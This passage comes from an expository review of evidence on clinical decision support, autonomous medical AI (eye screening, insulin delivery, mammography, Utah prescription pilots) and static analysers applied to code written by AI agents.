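Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of alerts at the point of prescribing, and 58 reported better prescribing. That total overstates the strength of the evidence, because only 62% of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit, compared with 89% of the 56 studies that compared results before and after an alert or followed a trend over time. Most of the non-randomised studies did not account for seasonal changes in infections and prescriptions. Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes. Seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in intensive care, and one found more infections after surgery.

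*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) used stricter criteria, including only randomised trials and prospective cohort studies with a control group. It found eight, with 43,413 patients. The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of an event with alerts divided by the odds without them. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A ratio below 1 means that the event was less likely with alerts. For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks.

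| Outcome | Odds ratio with alerts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prescribing | 2.08 | 1.01 to 4.27 |
| Harm from the targeted interactions | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.34 |
| Death | 1.94 | 0.88 to 4.29 |

Alerts changed prescribing modestly, but their effect on harm could be anything from a large reduction to a moderate increase. Their effect on deaths is no more certain, because very few patients died (0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without).

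*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* covers many more kinds of alert and is more positive about them. It rates the evidence that alerts reduce medication errors as moderate, and the evidence that they prevent injuries from drugs as low. The net effect is hard to estimate because different studies, in different settings, reported the benefits and the harms.

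Errors are easier to reduce than injuries because most medication errors hurt nobody. Either the dose is only slightly wrong, or a pharmacist or nurse notices the mistake. If one dangerous order in 50 causes an injury, an alert that prevents 100 such orders prevents two injuries, and a trial would need a very large number of patients to distinguish two injuries from chance. The lack of a proven benefit is therefore weak evidence that alerts have none, but a hospital can't assume that fewer errors in the computer record will lead to healthier patients.

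### AI Consult, a language model that checks the notes

An alert that checks whether two drugs are safe together cannot detect a wrong diagnosis. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check the whole visit. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training in clinical medicine and handle conditions ranging from ear infections to heart disease.

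Penda had already tried a set of rules. Together with other efforts to improve quality, the rules raised adherence to guidelines for some common conditions from 40% to over 90%, but they covered only those conditions. The first version of Penda's language-model tool, AI Consult, gave advice when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice.

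The second version works in the background. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the steps:

1. The clinician fills in a part of the record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medications, and moves to the next field.
2. The software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with a summary of local guidelines and examples of good and bad entries.
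3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, usually within three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician can then leave the record unchanged.

AI Consult can therefore warn clinicians but not block them. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. A yellow alert pointed out his fast heart rate and suggested checking his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital defect.

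Penda adjusted the thresholds to limit alert fatigue. Early versions triggered red for gaps in the patient's history that were reasonable to point out but unrealistic to fill in a busy clinic, so Penda relaxed that threshold. Missing vital signs still triggered red.

### The first study of AI Consult

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits from early 2025, some with clinicians who had AI Consult and some with clinicians who did not. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. The error rates below are approximate and follow from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report for the main study period.

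| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 7% to 18% |

The panel found a treatment error in about half the visits even with the tool. The panel defined error broadly, to include leaving out advice to the patient or a plan for follow-up.

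The graders saw only the notes, so some of the apparent improvement may be better documentation of the same care. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were about a fifth longer than the other group's. The graders also agreed only moderately with each other on what counted as an error. OpenAI, whose model was under test, funded the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis.

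The results also depended on how Penda managed its staff. The software ran silently for the comparison group, so Korom and colleagues could measure the share of visits that would have ended with an unresolved red alert. At first, that share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts often did not act on them. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed a colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 13% in the main period, which reflects the combined effect of the software and the coaching.

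Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda telephoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of treatment quality. Those who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had come to the clinic wanting medicine.

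### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), tested the same tool on a firmer outcome, treatment failure. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as failed if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of family doctors judged these cases without knowing which group the patient was in.

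Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The unadjusted odds ratio was about 1.08, slightly worse for AI Consult. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours AI Consult. Neither difference is statistically significant.

The reversal most likely happened because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. The researchers randomised officers, and by the end the Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison makes AI Consult look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

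| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 failures in 1,000 patients (3.0%) | 16 in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 in 400 (0.75%) | 10 in 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 in 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with it because most of its patients attended the riskier clinic. This is called Simpson's paradox. The trial's main analysis adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, in effect comparing patients in similar circumstances. The estimate favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics.

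The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is less certain than a raw count. The trial recorded only 196 failures, fewer than two per officer, so the adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, and its readers could easily miss that the group with AI Consult had more failures.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Under similar assumptions, reliably detecting a 23% reduction would take roughly 40,000 patients. For rarer events such as hospitalisation and death, they estimated a trial would need more than 100,000. The trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

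Some control officers may also have learned from AI Consult, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of any benefit. They worked in the same clinics as colleagues who had the tool, and some had probably used it themselves, since the trial began four days after the first study ended.

### Where the benefit is lost

The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and how the officers responded to them.

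| | Share of the 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Officer followed it in part | 57.3% |
| Officer did not follow it | 23.2% |

Most of the advice was sound, but officers fully followed only a fifth of it. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Officers rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified responses. For example, an officer might add a missing detail to the notes but keep the prescription.

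These alerts were more accurate than typical interaction alerts, so false alarms cannot fully explain the weak response. But appropriate advice is not always useful. The officer who examined the four-month-old boy told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. In the first study, clinicians complained that some advice assumed drugs their clinics did not stock, and that explaining in the notes why a patient needed an injection did not stop the red alert. Clinicians may have had good reasons that they did not record for some of the responses the panel considered unjustified.

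We also can't tell from the review how many dangers AI Consult missed, because the panel looked only at alerts that had appeared. The review is therefore evidence about r in the earlier formula, but not about d. GPT-4o is much weaker than current models, and a newer model would probably detect more dangers. But better detection alone would not lead officers to act on more of the advice. Coaching did that in the first study, and the trial left it out to test the tool under ordinary conditions.

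Some benefit may also be lost if improvements in the notes don't change the care patients receive. In a separate review of 2,000 visits, the panel rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with AI Consult more highly. Yet these officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, compared with 79% in the control group, and did not use antibiotics correctly any more often. Many primary care patients also recover regardless of what the clinician does, so there are few failures for any tool to prevent.

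### Do assisted clinicians lose their skills?

Clinicians who work with an interlock still practise their skills, unlike the operators Bainbridge described, but they may pay less attention as they do. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun to use such software routinely. In examinations without it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of cases before routine use began and 22.4% afterward. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the drop as a signal that needs testing, because the study compared two periods without a control group. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had a heavier workload.

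*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it and after it was removed. The study measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With the software | After removal | Adjusted odds ratio, after against before |
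|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The fall in the Polish study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside both Norwegian intervals. The Norwegian study is therefore evidence against a loss that large, but not against a smaller one. But it too had no control group, and most of the inexperienced doctors used the software for only about 100 examinations. They were also gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

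Even if the Polish result is correct, it has to be weighed against the software's benefit. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. A gain of 14 percentage points with the software would outweigh a loss of six without it if doctors used the software in more than about 30% of examinations. The loss would matter most when the software breaks down or a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it.

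Clinicians may also learn from warnings. In the first AI Consult study, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who did not. Clinicians were avoiding some errors before the tool could point them out, although part of the drop may have come from learning what to write to avoid an alert. Nobody removed the tool afterward to see whether the improvement lasted.

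The timing of the help may explain some of the difference. With AI Consult, clinicians commit to a decision before they see the advice, so they still practise their judgement and then get feedback on it. The colonoscopy software marks a polyp while the doctor is looking for it, and may replace part of the doctor's search. No trial has yet compared the two arrangements directly.

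## Trials of software that makes the clinical decision itself

Clinical officers often didn't act fully on AI Consult's advice, even when it was sound. Software that makes the decision itself avoids this loss of benefit, because its decisions take effect without anyone having to accept them. Its mistakes take effect the same way, so a trial has to measure how often it is wrong and whether a later step in the patient's care catches the error.

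### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as guidelines recommend, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They tested IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for this damage and reaches a result without a doctor.

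A clinic employee photographs the patient's eyes. One algorithm checks the quality of the four images and, if they aren't good enough, prompts the employee to retake them or use drops to widen the pupils. A second algorithm looks for signs such as small haemorrhages and decides whether the patient has more than mild disease. If so, the patient should see an eye specialist; otherwise, they should be tested again in 12 months. If the images never become good enough, the software gives no diagnosis.

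The trial took place in ten primary care offices, where existing staff ran the system after four hours of training. For comparison, expert photographers took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded them. The centre completed its grading for 852 of the 892 participants who finished the trial.

| Software's result | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
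|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Images not good enough | 10 | 23 |

Sensitivity, the d of the earlier formula, is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. After statistical adjustment, and excluding people with poor images, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both estimates exceeded the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%, although the interval for sensitivity extends below its target. The software detected 37 of the 38 cases that threatened sight, so all but one of the people it missed had milder disease.

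In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison doesn't prove that the software is better than a specialist, but it suggests that its 87% is high for this task. Some of the trial's researchers had ties to the software's maker.

The value of the third possible result, poor images, depends on what the clinic does next. If it refers everyone with poor images, 183 of the 208 people with disease (88%) reach a specialist. If it sends them home, 173 (83%) do. A missed patient can be tested again a year later, but the second test may well fail for the same reason as the first, because the eye and the algorithm are the same.

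The software checks for only one disease. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software did not refer six of them. A specialist who examined those patients for diabetic damage might have noticed the enlarged cup.

### Whether more patients get screened and treated

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to either an AI eye exam during a diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye specialist, with an explanation of why the exam mattered. Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group had an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

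The software reported disease in 25 patients, and 16 of them (64%) then saw a specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but those patients were due a routine exam, while the 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease. Nearly the same number of patients saw a specialist in each group, 16 with the software and 18 with referral. The software mainly changed which patients went, since all 16 had a positive result and none of the 18 turned out to have the disease.

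A retina specialist reviewed the images and estimated a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms. The disease is less common in young people, so a larger share of alarms is false, as with medication alerts. Here a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, and the specialist can correct it before any treatment begins.

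Some of the benefit comes from having a camera in the clinic, since a person could grade the photographs remotely. The software's particular advantage is speed. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, describes a trial in Rwanda in which AI flagged 275 of 827 patients for referral. Of those who received the result immediately, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. The difference was barely statistically significant. Neither trial measured whether more patients kept their sight.

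### Automated insulin delivery

People who depend on insulin have to adjust their doses every day. Too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in blood glucose, and too little leaves it high for hours. An automated insulin delivery system takes over most of this work. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller predicts how it will change, and a pump adjusts the dose. Users of a hybrid system still have to enter their meals, which a fully closed-loop system doesn't require.

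These controllers typically cap the insulin the pump can give automatically, and reduce or suspend delivery when they predict low blood glucose. The suspension is an interlock inside a system that also chooses the dose. If the controller loses the sensor's signal, the pump usually returns to a preset rate. This is safer than adjusting the dose without current readings, but not completely safe, because food, exercise and illness change how much insulin a person needs.

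Trials usually measure time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The best evidence for young children comes from a 2023 trial by Wadwa and colleagues, summarised in *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. For type 2 diabetes, *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which each patient used a fully closed-loop system for 20 days and conventional treatment for another 20.

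| Participants | Automated delivery | Comparison | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 children aged 2 to 5 with type 1 diabetes, hybrid system | 69.3% | 55.9% | 12.4 (9.5 to 15.3), adjusted |
| 786 adults with type 2 diabetes, ten trials | – | – | 22.1 (17.1 to 27.2) |
| 26 adults with type 2 diabetes on dialysis, fully closed loop | 52.8% | 37.7% | 15.1 (8.0 to 22.2) |

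The children's glucose stayed in range for about three more hours a day. This is much stronger evidence of benefit than the trials of medication alerts produced, partly because glucose changes within minutes and every patient contributes thousands of readings. But time in range is only a proxy for the complications that patients care about, most of which take years to develop. The comparison may also overstate the controller's benefit for the adults on dialysis, because they couldn't see their sensor readings during conventional treatment and some might have dosed better if they had.

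The fully closed-loop system improved time in range without causing more lows. Patients spent 0.1% of the time below 70 mg/dL with it and 0.2% without it. One patient had a severe low during the closed-loop period, but the algorithm was not running at the time. I would still count this event in the safety record of the whole system, because patients have to live with its interruptions. A trial of 26 people is too small to estimate how often severe lows occur. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes the plan for a larger one, with 244 adults over 26 weeks.

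### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second reader unnecessary for most women. The software scored each exam from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read exams scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also gave the radiologists decision support. The comparison group had standard double reading.

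Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0. An expert panel reports in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the AI group also needed 44% less reading. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

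Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's latest results therefore count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. These were 12% less frequent in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that interval cancers would not become meaningfully more frequent. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers reflect harm to patients more closely than detection rates do, but they are still an indirect measure of deaths.

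MASAI is strong evidence that AI can replace the second reader for most exams. It did not test replacing the first reader, because a radiologist read every mammogram and people decided which women to recall. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* gives some idea, from Norwegian data, of what removing both readers would do. The software version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave that score to 93.5%. If nobody read the exams with lower scores, screening would miss about one in eight of those cancers with the older version and one in fifteen with the newer one.

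The software also flags some cancers that radiologists miss. Each version gave a score of 10 to about 45% of the exams that preceded an interval cancer. Since radiologists and the software don't always miss the same cancers, it makes sense to use both. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and added AI as an independent third reader that could send an exam to a consensus meeting. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the three together did better than the usual two. This arrangement is closer to an interlock and saves no reading time.

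### Prescriptions in Utah

State and federal laws don't ordinarily allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has temporarily relaxed state rules for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews them. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it won't intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a renewal works:

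1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the medicine's label.
2. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent dose or schedule.
3. It asks about the medicine's effect, side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

The software cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Utah went further with a pilot that Nolla Health launched in September 2026. Nolla's software issues first prescriptions for acne, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports. It can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it does not treat severe acne. Each company's software is meant to become more autonomous in stages.

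| Stage | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's first prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves each one beforehand, for 250 patients | A doctor approves each one beforehand, for 100 patients |
| 2 | A doctor reviews each one afterward, for 1,000 patients | Doctors review prescriptions daily afterward, for 500 patients |
| 3 | Doctors review 5% to 10% each month | Doctors review a sample each week |

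The office later made Doctronic's first stage stricter. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office still has to agree to the move.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when doctors still had to approve every renewal. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The software referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31% of these referrals were too cautious.

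The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the software, and might have objected to some of the others too. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. More importantly, Doctronic's reviewers judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor probably missed it too, and their agreement would not reveal the error.

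The American College of Physicians raised the related concern that a renewal that looks routine can be complicated, and that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the office examined whether Doctronic should be required to have access to a patient's existing health record. Access would give the software another way to find information the patient did not mention.

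About three months into the pilot, the office had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to its page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but it also had no robust evidence of benefit. The lack of incidents is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone, because a clinician had authorised every request. The numbers are also small. Even if none of 250 patients had serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. In April, the state's medical licensing board asked for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, which was a fair answer for the first stage but doesn't apply to the later ones.

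### When adding a person lowers accuracy

Keeping a doctor in the process does not always make it more accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content tended to show gains. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

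A little arithmetic explains this pattern. Suppose an AI is right in a share a of cases, and a person reviews its answers. The person corrects a share c of the wrong answers but changes a share s of the right ones to wrong ones. Accuracy with the reviewer is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c.

The reviewer raises accuracy only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a).

| AI's accuracy alone | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to change a wrong answer than a right one |
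|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

For example, an AI that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases makes 100 errors. A reviewer who corrects half of those errors but wrongly changes a tenth of the right answers fixes 50 cases and spoils 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. This is the base-rate problem again, with the person as the detector and the AI's errors as the rare danger.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. In Utah, the second doctor agreed with the software in about two-thirds of the disputed renewals. If the second doctors were right, the first doctors' objections were wrong about twice as often as they were right, so the review introduced more errors than it prevented. But the review could still be worthwhile, because asking a patient an unnecessary question does little harm, while renewing the wrong drug may do a lot.

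Vaccaro and colleagues' average is now partly out of date, because the experiments predate today's much more accurate models. Reviewers have more trouble improving on a better model, unless they have information the model lacks. The result also depends on the comparison. People in those experiments generally did better with AI than without it, so a clinic that can't let the AI decide alone may still benefit from giving it to staff.

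MASAI, a newer trial, found a clear gain from combining radiologists with AI. The trial used the AI's score to assign a second reader to the exams most likely to contain cancer. Radiologists made the final decision on every exam, and they weren't reviewing a finished diagnosis from the AI. No group of women had their mammograms read only by AI, so the trial can't show whether the combination was better than AI alone.

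### How autonomous these systems are

Calling all of these systems autonomous would hide large differences in what people still do.

| System | What the software decides | What people still do | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Whether to refer or retest in a year | Take the photographs, confirm the diagnosis and treat | End-to-end autonomy for screening |
| Hybrid insulin delivery | Most dose adjustments | Report meals, answer alarms and take over if it stops | Partial automation |
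| Fully closed-loop insulin delivery | All routine doses | Answer alarms and take over if it stops | Between partial automation and end-to-end autonomy |
| MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read | Read every exam and decide on recalls | Sorting and decision support |
| Doctronic, first stage | Which renewals to propose | Approve each one | An agent that a person checks |
| Doctronic, later stages | Which renewals to send to the pharmacy | Handle escalated cases and review afterward | End-to-end autonomy for routine renewals |

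Eye screening software comes closest to end-to-end autonomy, because no doctor reviews the result before the patient receives it. It handles the whole task only if the task is defined as screening. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* points out that the software identifies patients who need a specialist rather than giving a final diagnosis. Closed-loop insulin delivery is less autonomous. Its user is like the driver of a Level 3 car, who doesn't have to supervise but must be ready to take over when prompted.

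Software for eye screening and insulin delivery succeeded at tasks with few possible outputs and a result that researchers could measure well. Prescription renewal also has few outputs, but its harms are rarer and slower to appear, so researchers need far more patients to judge it. Companies also choose tasks for early trials because they expect the software to do well, so these successes are a poor guide to how it would manage a patient with several illnesses and no clear diagnosis.

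The systems also need a doctor or specialist as their safe state, to take the cases they can't handle. This is a problem in places with few doctors, where autonomous care would be most useful. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A patient whose case the software escalates may therefore wait as long as before, unless the company's own doctors can see them remotely.

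## Field data and experiments on linters, approval checks and coding agents

Companies give AI agents more freedom in software than in medicine, partly because programmers can usually undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of the code, while doctors often can't undo harm to a patient. Software projects also keep a record of every change, so researchers can study far more decisions than in a medical trial, though mostly without random assignment.

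### What linters and static analysers do

A linter checks code for patterns that often cause problems, without running the code. The example below is a shortened version of code that the coding agent Devin added to Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting text from websites.

```python
async def generate_llms_text(self, url, max_urls=None):
    return await self.async_generate_llms_text(
        url, max_urls=max_urls, cache=cache)
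```

The last line passes on `cache`, which the code never defines. Python doesn't check for this in advance, so the program starts normally and fails only when someone uses this function. A linter reports the mistake within seconds. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that it stayed in Firecrawl's code for 42 days before the maintainer fixed it.

The next function triggers a false alarm.

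```python
def on_message(event, context):
    save(event)
```

A linter may correctly warn that the function never uses `context`. But if the messaging system that calls the function always supplies two values, deleting `context` to satisfy the linter will break the program. The linter can't account for this because the reason for keeping `context` lies outside the code it reads.

A deeper static analyser follows values from one function into another. Facebook's analyser, Infer, found this bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library:

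```c
revtm = X509_gmtime_adj(NULL, 0);
i = revtm->length + 1;
```

The first line calls another function to get a date, and the second reads the date's length. Both lines look correct, but the other function sometimes returns nothing, and then the second line crashes the program. To detect this, Infer has to determine what the other function can return. When Facebook released Infer to the public, it explained that a test checks a single run of a program, whereas static analysis can check many possible runs at once, and sometimes all of them.

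Linters and static analysers normally only warn. They become a block when a company refuses to accept code until the warnings are gone.

### Infer at Facebook

At first, Facebook ran Infer overnight on all of its Android app's code. The Infer team chose 20 to 30 of the reported bugs and assigned them to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

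Facebook then ran Infer on each change as a programmer submitted it for review, and Infer posted its findings as comments beside the code. The fix rate rose from about 0% to over 70%, although the analyser and its false alarm rate had not changed. In the earlier formula, r rose from almost 0 to about 0.7 while d stayed the same.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. A bug from the overnight list interrupted other work, while a comment during review arrived when they were already thinking about that code. The comment also went to the person who had just written the code, whereas the author of an older bug might have left the company.

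This was not a controlled trial, and the two sets of bugs differed. The overnight list covered code already in use, which a developer may reasonably leave alone if it seems to work, while the review comments covered only new code. But the gap is so large that this difference probably doesn't explain all of it. Good timing is not enough by itself, since medication alerts also appear at the moment of decision and doctors override most of them. Infer's reports were probably more accurate than many of those alerts.

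A fix rate also doesn't measure how many bugs an analyser misses. Another Facebook analyser, Zoncolan, detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs the company knew about. Its share of all severe security bugs may be lower, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones.

### Which warnings developers act on

Action rates elsewhere can be far lower. *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (2025) collected warnings from Infer and another analyser, Flawfinder, on 500 popular C projects. It counted 1,889 warnings that developers had acted on and 39,052 false alarms, so the action rate was below 5%. This rate isn't directly comparable with Infer's at Facebook, because Flawfinder may have produced many of the false alarms and developers on these projects may never have seen the warnings.

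Switching off the worst rules would not solve the problem. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (Kószó, Aladics and colleagues, 2025) gathered over a million warnings from 102 Java projects and counted a warning as acted on if it disappeared when a developer changed the code around it. Of the 251 rules that produced warnings in one of the two analysers, 231 produced some that developers acted on and some that they left alone. Whether a warning matters therefore depends heavily on the surrounding code. The measure is imperfect because a developer who rewrites a function for another reason may remove a warning without having read it.

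*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which developers never addressed 56% of security warnings. They were more likely to fix warnings that gave enough context to understand and repair the problem. In another study it covers, Microsoft developers were willing to accept some missed problems in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

Newer tools use AI to separate real warnings from false ones. An AI system that tries to fix every warning will also change code that doesn't need fixing, so *CodeCureAgent* (2025) uses an agent that first decides whether a warning is real and attempts a repair only if it is.

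### Linters on AI-written code

Liu and colleagues ran two linters and a security scanner on 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) that AI tools had written in 6,299 public projects. They scanned the code before and after each commit to separate new problems from old ones. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem.

| Type of problem | Number introduced | Share | Compared with problems that AI commits fixed |
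|---|---|---|---|
| Code that is hard to maintain | 432,748 | 89.3% | Slightly fewer introduced than fixed |
| Errors that can make a program fail | 28,931 | 6.0% | More introduced than fixed |
| Insecure patterns | 22,687 | 4.7% | About 1.5 times as many introduced as fixed |

The errors in the second row came from 1,650 commits, or about 0.5% of the total. Those commits averaged more than 17 errors each, probably because one missing definition can trigger a warning on every line that needs it. Many of the insecure patterns were not exploitable when the agent wrote them but could become exploitable after later changes. In a hand-checked sample, about 14% of all the warnings were false alarms.

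Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was similar for problems less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). This suggests that developers who remove a problem usually do so early and that the rest tend to stay. The study covered only AI-written commits, so it can't show whether people would have introduced fewer problems.

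### A linter inside the agent

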